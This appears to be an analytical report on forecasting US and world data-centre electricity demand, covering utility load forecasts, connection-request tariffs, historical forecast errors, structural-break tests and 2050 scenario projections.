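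In each of 100,000 runs, Manickaraj and colleagues drew one growth rate for the years to 2030 and another for 2030 to 2035 from 15 published forecasts. The earlier rates ranged from 7% to 27% a year. Three-quarters of the runs gave between 6.7 and 11 GW in 2031, and 218 runs, or 0.22%, exceeded the utilities' 14.3 GW. In a second set of runs, which added improvements in cooling, hardware and algorithms, the middle three-quarters fell to between 4.7 and 8.7 GW, and 13 runs exceeded 14.3 GW. They treat the second set as a lower bound because some of the published forecasts already allow for efficiency.

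The 0.22% probability is much less reliable than it looks. In the published percentiles, the fastest runs grow 27% a year until 2029 and slow sharply in 2030, but the study's table of rates has the faster period lasting until 2030. Another year at 27% would take those runs to 14.2 GW in 2030 and past the utilities' figure in 2031. The percentiles suggest that at least 2.5% of runs drew that rate, so the extra year would raise the probability more than tenfold.

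The growth rate needed to add 10 GW by 2031 also depends on the starting point. Utility filings suggest that data centres in the region already need between 5.1 and 6.7 GW. The required rate is 22% a year from 4.3 GW but 16% from 6.7 GW, and the median rate in the sample for the years to 2030 is 15%. Nine of the 15 forecasts are for the whole world, and the study assumes that the Southeast will grow at the same rate. If developers prefer Georgia to other places, the region will grow faster. The simulation therefore shows that the utilities expect more growth than most analysts' rates would imply, but not how likely the utilities are to be wrong, because the spread of published forecasts is not a probability distribution for the outcome.

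### The case that these forecasts are too high

Duplicate requests are the most obvious problem. Koomey told St. John, in *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That's a big problem*, that a developer may approach five or more utilities about a single data centre. If five utilities each give a 1 GW project a realisation rate of 50%, their forecasts together contain 2.5 GW, which is 1.5 GW more than the project's full size. This excess is hard to remove because tech companies and developers keep their searches secret and utilities don't share what they know. Koomey and co-authors from GridLab, a non-profit that advises on the grid, were more cautious in their March 2026 guide for regulators, which listed inflated and duplicate requests among the open questions that may lead to overestimates.

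London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), a report for the Southern Environmental Law Center, explains why developers file several connection requests. Filing is cheap, and a developer usually signs a binding contract only after learning what the connection will cost and when it will be ready. A place in several queues is valuable because a data centre takes two to three years to design, permit and build, while power plants and transmission lines can take longer. A former Google engineering director estimated that there were five to ten times as many requests as data centres under construction. Speculators also file requests, sometimes with land but no tenant. Server-farm requests during the dot-com boom were also a poor guide to later electricity use.

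Early-stage projects make up most of some pipelines. RMI reports that Georgia Power's pipeline for 2032 exceeded 68 GW in May 2026, about four times the utility's historic peak demand. More than 60 GW of it had no binding commitment. EPRI assumes that 10% of early-stage capacity is built in its medium scenario and 30% in its high scenario, a difference of 12 GW when applied to 60 GW.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that utilities overstate national data-centre growth by 2030 by roughly 25 GW. They compared the utilities' 90 GW with a projection of 65 GW that the investment bank TD Cowen derived from chip shipments, and with about 60 GW of projects in a commercial tracker. TD Cowen's projection dates from mid-2024, but Berkeley Lab's 2026 reference case is similar. It implies 52 GW of extra average draw between 2024 and 2030, which is a peak of about 64 GW at the 82% load factor (average use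 divided by peak) of Dominion's large data centres in Virginia. EPRI's high scenario gives roughly 85 GW, still below the utilities' total.

Wilson and colleagues also found that the utilities' forecasts imply a load factor of 96% for new demand of all kinds. They suspect that some planners assume large customers run at full load all year, which is unrealistic.

London Economics International compared forecasts of data-centre growth with the supply of chips. Forecasts for grids that cover 77% of American generating capacity added up to 57 GW of growth from 2025 to 2030. The firm estimated that the world's chip factories could support only 63 GW of new data-centre demand over that period. To meet the forecasts, the United States would need more than 90% of the new chips, but it accounts for slightly less than half of demand today.

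The argument assumes that chip production grows 10.7% a year, which now looks too slow. IDC later forecast that accelerator shipments would rise about 18% a year to 2030, and the IEA expects the world to add 120 GW of data-centre capacity by then. American growth of 57 GW would be just under half of that, close to the country's present share. But utilities' forecasts have also risen, and 90 GW would be three-quarters of the IEA's total. Chip supply therefore no longer rules out the older forecasts, but it still casts doubt on the newer ones.

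Utilities also have little reason to be sceptical of connection requests. A regulated utility earns an approved return on the power plants and lines it builds, and its customers pay for them. London Economics International notes that regulators can refuse to pass on imprudent spending, which limits this incentive to build. Manickaraj and colleagues show that Georgia Power consistently overestimated peak demand in its forecasts from 2007 to 2016, but its forecasts from 2017 until the early 2020s were much closer. The incentive existed throughout, so it can't by itself explain why the errors shrank.

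### Signed contracts and rising forecasts

Developers are turning many grid connection requests into contracts. When RMI reviewed AEP Ohio, the utility had 17.8 GW of data-centre contracts for the years to 2035, compared with its typical total peak of 10.5 GW. In December 2025 Georgia's regulators allowed Georgia Power to procure about 10 GW of generating capacity, mainly for data centres. Wilson and colleagues count 16 data-centre projects of about 1 GW or more, totalling nearly 30 GW, that are due in 2026 and 2027. About half had begun construction by late 2025. Capacity is also growing quickly, and in Texas it rose 55% in the year to July 2025.

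Several forecasters have raised their projections as this evidence has come in. EPRI raised its projection by 60%. Wilson and colleagues think the utilities' total is probably too high, but say it could be too low. The large technology companies have increased their spending plans since Microsoft decided in early 2025 to pause some projects, a decision London Economics International had cited as a sign that developers were pulling back.

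These points are not equally strong evidence. A contract makes a customer pay for capacity, but the customer may still use much less. Upward revisions based on counting requests are weak evidence, because speculative filings would also raise the total. Buildings under construction are the strongest evidence, and EPRI includes most or all of them even in its low scenario. About 380 TWh is therefore a fairly solid minimum for 2030, provided that the new buildings are used as heavily as EPRI assumes. The disagreement is mostly about projects still in planning.

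### What tariffs and stricter rules changed

Utilities can learn which requests are serious by charging for them. In 2025 Ohio's regulators approved a tariff, a set of rates and rules, for data centres served by AEP Ohio. Developers must show that they are financially viable and pay non-refundable study fees. For 12 years they must pay for at least 85% of the energy they request, even if they use less, and they owe a fee if they leave early. Requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, according to Bessasparis and colleagues, and RMI reports that developers signed new contracts for 5.6 GW.

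| | Rule | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | Minimum payments, study fees and exit fees | 2030 demand down by about a third, to 7.6 GW |
| Indiana Michigan Power | Long-term commitments, and regulators must approve any cut in contracted capacity | 2030 demand down by about half, to 3.2 GW |
| PJM | Firm commitments from projects due within three years, with milestones or discounts for later ones | 2028 summer peak down by 4.4 GW, or 2.6% |

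*The two utilities' forecasts cover all their demand. PJM runs the grid in an area from New Jersey to Illinois.*

RMI concludes that the tariffs screened out speculative projects. The timing supports this, but a before-and-after comparison can't show where the missing projects went. A developer deterred by Ohio's terms may have built in another state, which would improve Ohio's forecast but leave the national total unchanged. Pipelines also shrink for other reasons. Georgia Power's pipeline shrank by 6 GW in one quarter of 2025 as projects dropped out.

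A tariff also causes a structural break in the realisation rate. AEP Ohio's 5.6 GW of new contracts are 19% of the original 30 GW of requests but 43% of the 13 GW that remained. Applying the 19% rate to the remaining 13 GW would give a forecast of only about 2.4 GW. Realisation rates from one utility are therefore a poor guide to another with different fees.

PJM's stricter rules lowered only its near-term forecast. POWER's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory* (2026) reports a 1.6% cut to the summer 2026 forecast, with large loads accounting for 0.7 percentage points and a weaker economic outlook for 0.5. PJM raised its forecast of growth in summer peak demand over the next decade from 3.1% to 3.6% a year, or from about 36% to 42% in total. It applies its new commitment requirements in full only to projects due within three years. Uncertain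 later projects can still be counted at a discount, so forecast growth remains steepest in the years with the least evidence.

Pennsylvania has tried to deal with duplicate requests through a recent law that gives its utility commission access to contracts between utilities and customers, and encourages the commission to compare them with PJM and other states.

### Forecasts against measured demand

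Few utilities have published back-tests like ERCOT's, but meter readings elsewhere also show that data centres use less than they request. The Californian utility PG&E found that data centres' peak loads averaged 67% of nameplate capacity. In another large utility's territory, where planners often assume load factors above 90%, Bessasparis and colleagues found that only two data centres had a load factor that high and fewer than half exceeded 80%. In Georgia, staff have said that data centres have mostly fallen short of expectations because of cancellations, delays and lower load than planned.

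ERCOT's 50%, PG&E's 67% and the 20% to 30% daily peaks in DNV's sample are not interchangeable. They are ratios of different kinds of load to different measures of capacity, and they depend on the age of the sites because load grows for years after opening. A planner who used the wrong one could be off by a factor of two. None of them measures how many requests are cancelled.

Total electricity sales are a broader check on these forecasts. Koomey (2026), in *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, compared four Ohio utility areas and found significant recent growth only in AEP Ohio's. His national figures show electricity use growing 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, after no growth between 2018 and 2023. The utilities' 2025 filings imply growth of 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2030. The EIA expects 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption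 is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026).

The filings could still be right, since planners may expect most of the large projects to open late in the decade. But if the EIA is right about 2026 and 2027, reaching the total in the filings would require US electricity use to grow more than 8% a year from 2028 to 2030, a pace the country last sustained in the 1950s.

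## Forecasts from income and prices, and the breaks in electricity demand

Utilities were forecasting total electricity demand long before data centres mattered to them. They estimate how demand responded in the past to income, prices, population and weather, then apply the same responses to forecasts of those drivers. The US record of these forecasts includes two structural breaks in demand growth, one after 1973 and one around 2007, and most forecasters missed both.

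### The regression

A typical equation is

ln D = a + b ln Y + c ln N + d ln P + w W + u

where D is electricity demand in a given year, Y is GDP per person, N is population, P is the price of electricity after inflation and W measures how hot or cold the year was. The last term, u, is whatever the drivers leave unexplained. The forecaster picks the values of a, b, c, d and w that make the squared errors over past years as small as possible. Because demand and the first three drivers are in logarithms, b, c and d are elasticities.

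Suppose b is 0.6, c is 1 and d is −0.15. If income per person grows 1.5% a year, population 0.5% and the price 1%, demand grows by 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.15, or 1.25% a year.

*Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) describes how 12 large utilities in the western United States forecast electricity demand in the mid-2000s. Most used some kind of regression. They usually forecast the number of homes and businesses separately from use per customer, and asked their largest industrial customers about their plans. Four reported price elasticities, all between −0.10 and −0.20, while two others found no significant response to price. About three-quarters took their economic and population forecasts from outside sources, most of them proprietary, so regulators could not examine the most important input.

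A recession enters such a forecast as a lower path for income. In the example, income 4% below its expected path lowers demand by about 2.4%. Demand catches up if income does, and otherwise stays about 2.4% lower. In both cases, demand grows 1.25% a year once income is growing 1.5% a year again. The forecaster can make the recession as deep or as long as the evidence suggests, but b stays at 0.6 because it is a single number estimated from past years. If customers have started to use less additional electricity for each extra dollar of income, no choice of GDP path will represent that correctly.

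### After 1973

American electricity use grew about 7% a year for most of the period after the Second World War while electricity prices fell, according to *Electric Utilities*, a chapter of a 1970s federal report. At that rate, use doubled every ten years. Total energy use, which includes fuel for cars and heating, kept pace with GDP so closely that people at the time spoke of an "ironclad link", as Koomey recalls in *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*.

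In 1973 Arab oil exporters imposed an embargo, and energy prices rose steeply. Total energy use then stayed roughly flat while GDP continued to grow. Electricity use, which had been growing faster than GDP, now grew only as fast. Growth in electricity use slowed to between 2% and 3% a year in the 1980s and 1990s, according to EIA's *U.S. economy and electricity demand growth are linked, but relationship is changing* (2013).

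*What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviews long-range forecasts of American energy use in 2000. Actual use was 103 exajoules (EJ, each equal to 278 TWh), at the very bottom of the range that forecasters considered in the 1970s.

| Forecast of US energy use in 2000 | Method | Forecast (EJ) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | Trends for each use, economic data and judgement | 141 | +37% |
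| Dupree and West, last official forecast before the embargo | Energy grows in step with GDP | 201 | +95% |
| Dupree, revised in 1975 | Adds higher prices and new policies | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | Regressions on prices and income | 168 | +63% |

Dupree's revision, two years after the embargo, removed less than a third of the error. The 1963 study's forecast for 1980 was almost exactly right because energy use grew faster than forecast in the 1960s and slower in the 1970s, and the errors cancelled. Checking only the 1980 figure would have made the study's assumption of steady growth look sound.

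Electricity forecasters were slow to adjust too. *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (Hudson, 1993) tracks the ten-year forecasts that utilities submit to the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body. In 1977 the utilities expected growth of 5.7% a year, which would have raised demand 74% in a decade, compared with 22% to 34% at growth of 2% to 3% a year. They lowered their forecast every year until 1987, when it was close to 2%. That was slightly too low, as demand grew about 3% a year over the next few years, and the utilities raised their forecasts only cautiously.

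These errors alone don't prove that the relation between demand and its drivers changed. Prices rose and the economy slowed, so a regression given the right path for both would also have projected slower growth. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* similarly attributes the errors in the forecasts of 1974 to 1983 to the unexpected economic slowdown, together with either persistently high electricity prices or a failure to see how strongly customers would respond to them.

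Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast is better evidence of a break. They assumed prices for 2000 of about $25 a barrel for oil and 6 cents per kWh for electricity, close to the actual ones, and still overestimated energy use by 63%. Craig and colleagues cite later work finding that models of this type match actual energy use in 2000 only with prices several times higher than the real ones. The equations could not represent technology that improved in response to high prices and kept its gains when prices fell.

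A study of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982, which Craig and colleagues also cite, found that regression did no better than extending trends or using judgement for any group of customers. The California Energy Commission was more successful because it based its forecasts on what people used electricity for. By the late 1970s nearly every household in the Sacramento valley had an air conditioner, so new air conditioners could add little more demand, and the commission correctly predicted that growth would slow. The prediction could have been wrong if people had built much larger houses, but it did not depend on the past relation between income and demand continuing.

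### Around 2007

The break of the 2000s is harder to date. Koomey finds that electricity use tracked GDP almost exactly from the 1970s until the mid-1990s and then fell behind. Schleede, in *Is the Tie between Electricity Demand and Economic Growth BROKEN?*, puts the change in 1996 or 1997. But demand kept growing for another decade, and EIA's *After more than a decade of little change* (2025) describes it as flat only from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s. The dates differ because electricity demand first slowed relative to GDP, and stopped growing only later, around the time of the 2008 recession. Hirsh and Koomey (2015), in *Electricity Consumption and Economic Growth*, advised utilities to prepare for lower growth, but demand had already been flat for most of a decade.

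The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook* projects American energy use decades ahead, and the agency regularly compares old editions with outcomes. The errors in its projections of total electricity sales show the break in demand as it happened.

| Edition | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 17.4 |
| 2005 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 11.1 | 8.4 | 10.5 | 14.2 | 16.1 |
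| 2007 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| 2009 | | −0.2 | 1.7 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 2011 | | | | −0.2 | −1.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

*Percentage error in projected electricity sales, from the EIA's 2014 review. Positive numbers mean that the projection was too high.*

The 2007 edition's forecast was 8.2% too high in 2009, at the bottom of the recession, 5.3% too high in 2010, and 12.1% too high by 2013. The growth in the error after 2010 is the pattern a break in the growth rate would produce. If the recession had been a temporary deviation, the error would have continued to shrink, and if it had caused only a one-off drop in the level of demand, the error would have settled near 5%. At the end of 2010, however, a planner could reasonably have concluded that demand was catching up. Even the 2011 edition, which the EIA prepared knowing about the recession, was too high within two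 years.

Part of the growing error came from a weak recovery in GDP, and part from a change in the relation between GDP and electricity demand. Figures in Electricity Forum's *U.S. Electricity Sales Projections Continue to Fall* allow a rough split. The EIA had expected GDP to grow 2.7% a year from 2015 to 2030 and electricity 1.3%, a ratio of 0.48. It later lowered these rates to 2.1% and 0.3%. At the old ratio, slower economic growth would have reduced electricity growth only to 1.0%. The remaining 0.7 percentage points, more than two-thirds of the revision, came from a lower ratio, so a forecaster who had only put the recession into the old equation would have missed them.

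The EIA's overall record looks better. Its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review, 2014* reports an average absolute error of 4.9% for electricity sales and finds that 54% of the projections were too high. Averaging over decades, however, hides long runs of errors in the same direction. Nearly all the projections that the 2003 to 2008 editions made for later years were too high, so most of the low ones must come from earlier editions. Those earlier errors don't offset the later ones for a utility that builds a power plant based on a single edition.

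Some of the overestimates are deliberate, because the reference case assumes that laws and regulations stay as they are, and new ones have usually reduced energy use. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) also attributes overestimates to slower economic growth after the 2008 crisis, the pandemic and a shift towards less energy-intensive business, whereas the projections "assumed steady macroeconomic trends". The agency takes its GDP path from outside forecasters. In an earlier evaluation, it wrote that it could not anticipate economic cycles over the medium to long term and that its models did not capture them.

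The 12 western utilities that Carvallo and colleagues studied made similar errors. In plans from 2003 to 2007, they forecast that electricity use would grow between 0.6% and 2.6% a year. By 2014 actual growth had averaged close to zero, and 11 of the 12 had overestimated it. Their combined forecasts for all the years to 2014 were 7.5% above actual use, with individual errors ranging from 2% too low to 19% too high. Utilities that sold more to industry tended to have larger errors, since a factory can open or close without much warning. Carvallo and colleagues found that more complex models did somewhat better, unlike the study of the 1970s, though 12 utilities are a small sample.

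Most utilities assumed that the economy would recover as quickly as it had from earlier recessions. Avista, a utility based in Washington state, wrote in 2009 that the recession would end by 2011 and lowered its forecast of customer growth only from 1.8% to 1.7% a year. In 2011 it still expected the recession to end that year. It did not report that jobs and population in its area had begun to recover until its 2015 plan. Including a recession in the forecasting equation helped little when forecasters also assumed how long it would last.

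The industry's forecasts were too high year after year. RMI found that they overshot by about one percentage point for each year ahead, or 10% after a decade, according to Utility Dive. Koomey and colleagues compiled the filings of 14 utilities and grid operators that supply about three-quarters of American generation. The projections these organisations made from 2009 to 2023 were usually higher than what they later generated. In 2023 they raised their forecast sharply, to 26% growth by 2033.

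That record is a good reason to doubt the new forecasts, but it comes from years of flat demand, so it doesn't help predict the next change in trend. In 2013 the EIA wrote that it expected no sharp rebound in demand unless a new electricity-using device, such as the electric vehicle, spread very rapidly. AI servers now fit that description better than electric vehicles do.

### World demand and GDP since 2024

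The relationship between electricity demand and income may be changing again, this time in the other direction. The IEA reported in 2026 that world electricity demand grew faster than the economy in 2024, for the first time in three decades outside periods of crisis. Demand rose 4.4% that year and 3% in 2025. The agency expects growth of 3.6% a year from 2026 to 2030, about 50% above the average of the past decade, and describes this as a fundamental shift in a longstanding relationship.

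So far the shift is mostly a forecast. The IEA attributes part of the 2024 figure to intense heatwaves, and in 2025 the pattern slightly reversed, again because of weather. A regression with a weather term would account for some of that movement. The IEA bases its case more on the continued growth it expects in industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning and data centres.

The IEA projects that US electricity demand will grow nearly 2% a year to 2030, with data centres accounting for about half of the increase. A forecaster who estimates a GDP elasticity from such years without a separate term for data centres will attribute their growth to income and overestimate the effect of the next recession.

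### Testing for a break

An economist who suspects a break can check whether two regressions, one for the years before it and one for the years after, fit the data much better than a single regression. Two will always fit at least as well, because they have more coefficients to adjust, so the test has to allow for that. Gregory Chow set out the standard version in 1960. Let S be the sum of squared errors from the single regression, S₁ and S₂ the sums from the two separate ones, n the number of observations and k the number of coefficients in each regression. Then

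F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) ÷ k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) ÷ (n − 2k)]

The first bracket is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the second is the typical squared error that remains. If nothing changed, F should be around 1. A value far above that is evidence of a break.

The Chow test is valid only if the economist knows the date of the break in advance. The oil embargo provides such a date for 1973. The start of the 2008 recession is less suitable, because the relation between electricity demand and GDP had already changed in the 1990s, and that earlier change could produce a high F in a test at 2007. Choosing the date by looking for the sharpest bend in the data is worse, because random variation always produces one somewhere, so F will often be high even when the relation has not changed.

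Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method in the 1990s for finding breaks whose dates are unknown. A computer tries every way of dividing the series into segments of at least a minimum length and keeps the division with the smallest total squared error. The economist keeps adding breaks as long as each one improves the fit by more than a search through random noise would. To allow for the search, the threshold for F is much higher than in the Chow test. The method also gives a margin of error for each break date.

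Economists often set the minimum segment length at 15% of the series. Koomey's US data cover the 76 years from 1950 to 2025, so with that setting the method can't find a break later than about 2014. It can't yet show whether the recent growth in demand is a break, and by the time it can, utilities will have built or cancelled the power plants planned to meet that growth.

### Why forecasts fail

In the late 1990s, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry concluded that forecasts fail badly mainly because of breaks that shift the mean, which is the average level or growth rate to which an equation's forecasts return. Changes in elasticities matter much less if the mean stays the same.

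Suppose that electricity demand growth, in percent, is 0.6 + 0.7 × GDP growth, and that GDP normally grows 2% a year, so demand also grows 2%. If the elasticity then falls from 0.7 to 0.2 while the constant rises from 0.6 to 1.6, demand still grows 2% in a normal year, and the old equation continues to forecast well. It errs only when GDP growth is unusual. If GDP falls 2%, the old equation forecasts a 0.8% fall in demand, but demand rises 1.2%, an error of two percentage points for that year.

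If instead the elasticity stays at 0.7 and the constant falls from 0.6 to −0.4, demand grows 1% in a normal year. The old equation then overestimates growth by one percentage point every year, and its demand forecast is about 10% too high after ten years. RMI found errors of the same size in utilities' forecasts. This error can occur without a recession, so guarding only against a bad GDP forecast will not prevent it.

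An equation estimated over a long history also adjusts slowly to such a shift. If demand grew 7% a year for 25 years and then 2.5% a year, a forecaster who averaged all the data would still project 5.7% ten years after the break. The utilities that reported to NERC lowered their forecasts faster than that, so they must have given recent years extra weight.

Forecasters have three common remedies for a break. They can shorten the estimation window by dropping the years before the break. They can keep the old equation but correct its constant, so that the forecast starts from the latest actual value instead of the equation's estimate. Or they can average several forecasts that make different assumptions about the break. These remedies help only after a break, because none of them can be used to predict the next one.

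### A worked example on data-centre use

World data-centre electricity use is hard to forecast with these tools. In rounded figures, use starts at 200 TWh in 2010, grows 0.7% a year to 211 TWh in 2018, then grows 10% a year to 341 TWh in 2023. A forecaster in 2023 could project several very different totals for 2030.

| Forecast made in 2023 | Yearly growth | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Error if 10% growth lasts | Error if growth falls back to 0.7% |
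|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trend, as if no break had happened | 0.7% | 230 | −65% | −36% |
| First trend, corrected to start from 341 TWh | 0.7% | 358 | −46% | 0% |
| Average growth over the whole period | 4.2% | 454 | −32% | +27% |
| Recent trend only | 10% | 664 | 0% | +86% |

The four projections use the same data but range from about 230 to 660 TWh. The lowest is no longer credible because it is below data centres' 2023 consumption. Correcting the constant removes the error in level but leaves the growth rate unchanged. The whole-period average matches neither of the two growth rates in the data, but its worst error is the smallest of the four. Averaging the projections of 230, 454 and 664 TWh gives 449 TWh, with almost the same result. A planner who fears a large error in either direction might choose one of these averages while expecting it to be wrong.

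Using the recent trend alone is right if the break is permanent, but the trend is estimated from only five yearly growth rates. If those rates vary around their average with a standard deviation of seven percentage points, the margin of error on the five-year average is about six points either way. The true trend could therefore be from 4% to 16%, which gives a range of about 450 to 960 TWh by 2030.

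With the same variation, a Chow test on the 13 yearly growth rates gives an F of about 5.4, above the usual threshold of 4.8 for a break at a known date. But nobody announced a break in 2018, so a forecaster would have to find the date in the data. That raises the threshold to about 8.6, even before any allowance for such a short series. The result therefore counts as evidence of a break only if the forecaster had an independent reason to pick 2018.

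The data are also weaker than the test assumes. They come from models rather than meters, and the test treats their errors as independent, although an overestimate for one year makes growth look too high in that year and too low in the next. The choice of 2018 is suspicious because the apparent break falls exactly where the data source changes. The flat years come from the study by Masanet and colleagues, which ends in 2018, and the 2023 figure is the midpoint of Kamiya and Coroamă's range. The Borderstep Institute's estimate of 400 TWh for 2020 would move the break earlier or remove it. But better American data, based on server shipments, also show an upturn after 2017, so the break is probably real, though its size and exact date are much less certain.

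No test on these figures can show whether the faster growth will last. A forecaster in 2005 also had five years of rapid growth to extrapolate from, just before growth slowed. This time growth has sped up. A forecaster who shortened the window again, to 2025 alone, and extended the IEA's 17% growth for that year would project more than 1,060 TWh in 2030, raising the projection by another 60%.

Adding income to the equation would not settle the question either. The only world recession between 2010 and 2023 came in 2020, lasted a few months and coincided with a shift to online work. Any elasticity of data-centre use to GDP estimated from this period would depend heavily on demand in that unusual year.

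## Projections to 2050 tied to economic scenarios

Most forecasts of data-centre electricity use stop at 2030, and the simple methods in the last worked example already gave a range of 230 to 660 TWh for that year. Some planners still need figures for 2050, because many governments have set net-zero targets for about that date, warming depends on cumulative emissions, and many of the power plants and transmission lines built now will still be in use. The Australian Energy Market Operator, which plans the country's main grid, expects data centres to take 6% of grid demand in 2030 and 12% in 2050, according to e-mc2.gr's *Datacentres demand huge amounts of electricity*.

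Climate researchers have another reason to want an explicit figure for data-centre demand, because their models already include it implicitly. Energy statistics count data centres as commercial buildings, and modellers project the electricity use of commercial buildings from population, GDP and floor space. *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues, June 2026) shows how badly this method can underestimate demand. In one such model, all of North America's commercial buildings use 987 TWh in 2050, while the paper projects about 1,200 TWh for the region's data centres alone.

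### From income to a digital score to electricity

Climate researchers usually use the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five storylines of global development with figures for population, income and urbanisation. Middle of the Road continues past trends. Sustainability and Fossil-fuelled Development have rapid progress, Regional Rivalry has slow growth in a fragmented world, and Inequality has widening gaps between rich and poor. The storylines contain almost nothing about digital technology, so Fan and colleagues needed a driver to link them to data centres.

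The projections use the United Nations' E-Government Development Index, which scores countries from 0 to 1 on their telecommunications, education and online public services. *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, an earlier paper by Fan, Wilson and colleagues, estimated how the scores of 62 countries changed with GDP per person, research spending and population between 2003 and 2020. Applying those relationships to each pathway gave a digital score for every region up to 2050. The method is a proxy extrapolation with an extra step, because income and population determine the score, which then determines electricity use.

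The equation for that last step is

Δln E = β × Δln D + ε

where E is a region's data-centre electricity use, D is its digital score and Δln is the change in the logarithm over a period, usually five years. The elasticity, β, is the same for every region. The residual, ε, is whatever growth the score doesn't explain in a particular region. Fan and colleagues hold it constant, so a region that grew faster than its score implied keeps that advantage to 2050.

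They estimated β twice, once for years when efficiency gains cancelled out growing demand and once for years when demand outran them.

| | Efficiency offset growth | Demand outran efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2010–2017 | 2020–2024, extended to 2025 |
| Electricity estimates | Masanet and colleagues | IEA |
| Elasticity | −0.5 | 7.5 |
| Effect of a 2% rise in the score | −1% | +16% |
| Effect of a rise from 0.94 to 1.25 | −13% | 8.5 times as much |

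*Effects on electricity use, leaving out the regional residual.*

With an elasticity of 7.5, a 2% rise gives a 16% rise in electricity use, since 1.02 raised to the power 7.5 is about 1.16. Fan and colleagues project the rise from 0.94 to 1.25 for Sweden between 2020 and 2050. That is only about 1% a year, but depending on the elasticity, electricity use falls slightly or grows more than eightfold.

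### Results for 2050

The projections start from the IEA's regional estimates for 2030. In the Middle of the Road pathway, world data-centre electricity use reaches about 2,500 TWh in 2050, with a range of 770 to 4,300 TWh. The central figure is almost 5% of the 50,000 TWh of total electricity demand that the IEA projects under stated policies. The abstract gives 1,800 to 5,000 TWh across the five pathways, but that can't be the full range, because the lower bound for Middle of the Road is 770 TWh.

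Fan and colleagues set their central figure of 2,500 TWh just under halfway between the bounds, without deriving it from either elasticity. They chose that point because the IEA's central projection for 2035, about 1,200 TWh, is in roughly the same position between the agency's low and high cases of 700 and 1,700 TWh. The central figure therefore depends on a judgement about 2035 that they extended to 2050.

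Other estimates for 2050 are of similar size. Enerdata, an energy consultancy, projects 2,300 TWh in a scenario where governments meet their announced climate pledges. It expects North America to account for 35% of that, or about 800 TWh, a third less than Fan and colleagues project for the region. Fan and colleagues also cite a scenario from the oil company Shell in which AI-related computing infrastructure, a broader category than data centres, uses around 5,000 TWh.

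In North America and Europe, the gap between the two elasticities contributes more uncertainty than the choice of economic pathway. In Latin America and in the Middle East and Africa, the pathway contributes more, because data-centre markets there are young and depend more on income and internet access. Climate modellers usually vary the pathway and treat the resulting spread as the range of energy demand, which would leave out most of the uncertainty for data centres in rich countries.

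Two features of the method exaggerate this result. According to the earlier article, the digital score differs only modestly between pathways, so any quantity that depends on it will seem insensitive to the economy. The range for the sector also runs from the lowest bound in any pathway to the highest, so it includes some economic variation. The conclusion probably still holds in North America despite both problems, because −0.5 and 7.5 are so far apart.

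Fan and colleagues also tested what would happen if data centres spread more evenly around the world, in line with population or GDP. Demand in Latin America and in the Middle East and Africa then moved outside the range of all five pathways. A region's demand depends partly on where companies choose to build, and an index of local digital development can't predict that.

### AI computing in an energy-economy model

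*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI computing industry to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which finds the prices that balance supply and demand in energy markets for a given path of population and GDP. The model calculates the electricity use of American AI data centres as the number of computing operations demanded times the energy used per operation. Demand for operations has an income elasticity of 2.5 and a price elasticity of −0.7.

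In the baseline, where energy per operation stays constant, AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly 10% of American electricity. The 2030 figure is reasonable because it is close to Berkeley Lab's reference case, in which AI servers use 357 TWh that year, or about 410 TWh with the overhead of modern AI facilities.

| Change to the baseline | Electricity use |
|---|---|
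| Rapid: computing performance doubles about every 2.34 years until 2035 | Falls to "implausibly low levels" |
| Slow: performance rises about 180% a decade | Falls by less |
| Price elasticity of −0.2 or −1.2 | Changes by no more than 5% |
| Income elasticity of 3.5 | About 150% higher by mid-century |

In the baseline, electricity use grows from 420 to 830 TWh in twenty years, or about 3.5% a year. If energy per operation stayed fixed, computing would also grow by only 3.5% a year, yet the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025 alone. The 830 TWh figure is still possible, but only if computing grows much faster and efficiency improves greatly. If energy per operation fell 10% a year, for example, computing would have to grow about 15% a year to reach the same total.

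This also explains why the Rapid case fails. Efficiency doubles every 2.34 years, which cuts energy per operation by more than three-quarters between 2030 and 2035, while demand for computing still grows slowly. Kim and colleagues sensibly treat the Rapid case as a stress test rather than a plausible future.

The finding that price hardly affects demand is weaker than it looks. If changing the elasticity by 0.5 moves demand by at most 5%, the price of AI computing in the model can have changed by only about 10%, which is too little to move demand much whatever the elasticity. A large fall in the price of computing, or a large rise caused by a chip shortage, would be a better test.

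The "150% higher" demand in the income result may mean 150% of the baseline. Raising the income elasticity by one point multiplies demand by the factor by which income grows, and the baseline implies income growth of about 1.4% a year, or 50% over three decades. Demand would therefore be about 1.5 times the baseline, whereas "150% higher" suggests 2.5 times. On the first reading, the 2050 figure would be about 1,250 TWh instead of about 2,100 TWh.

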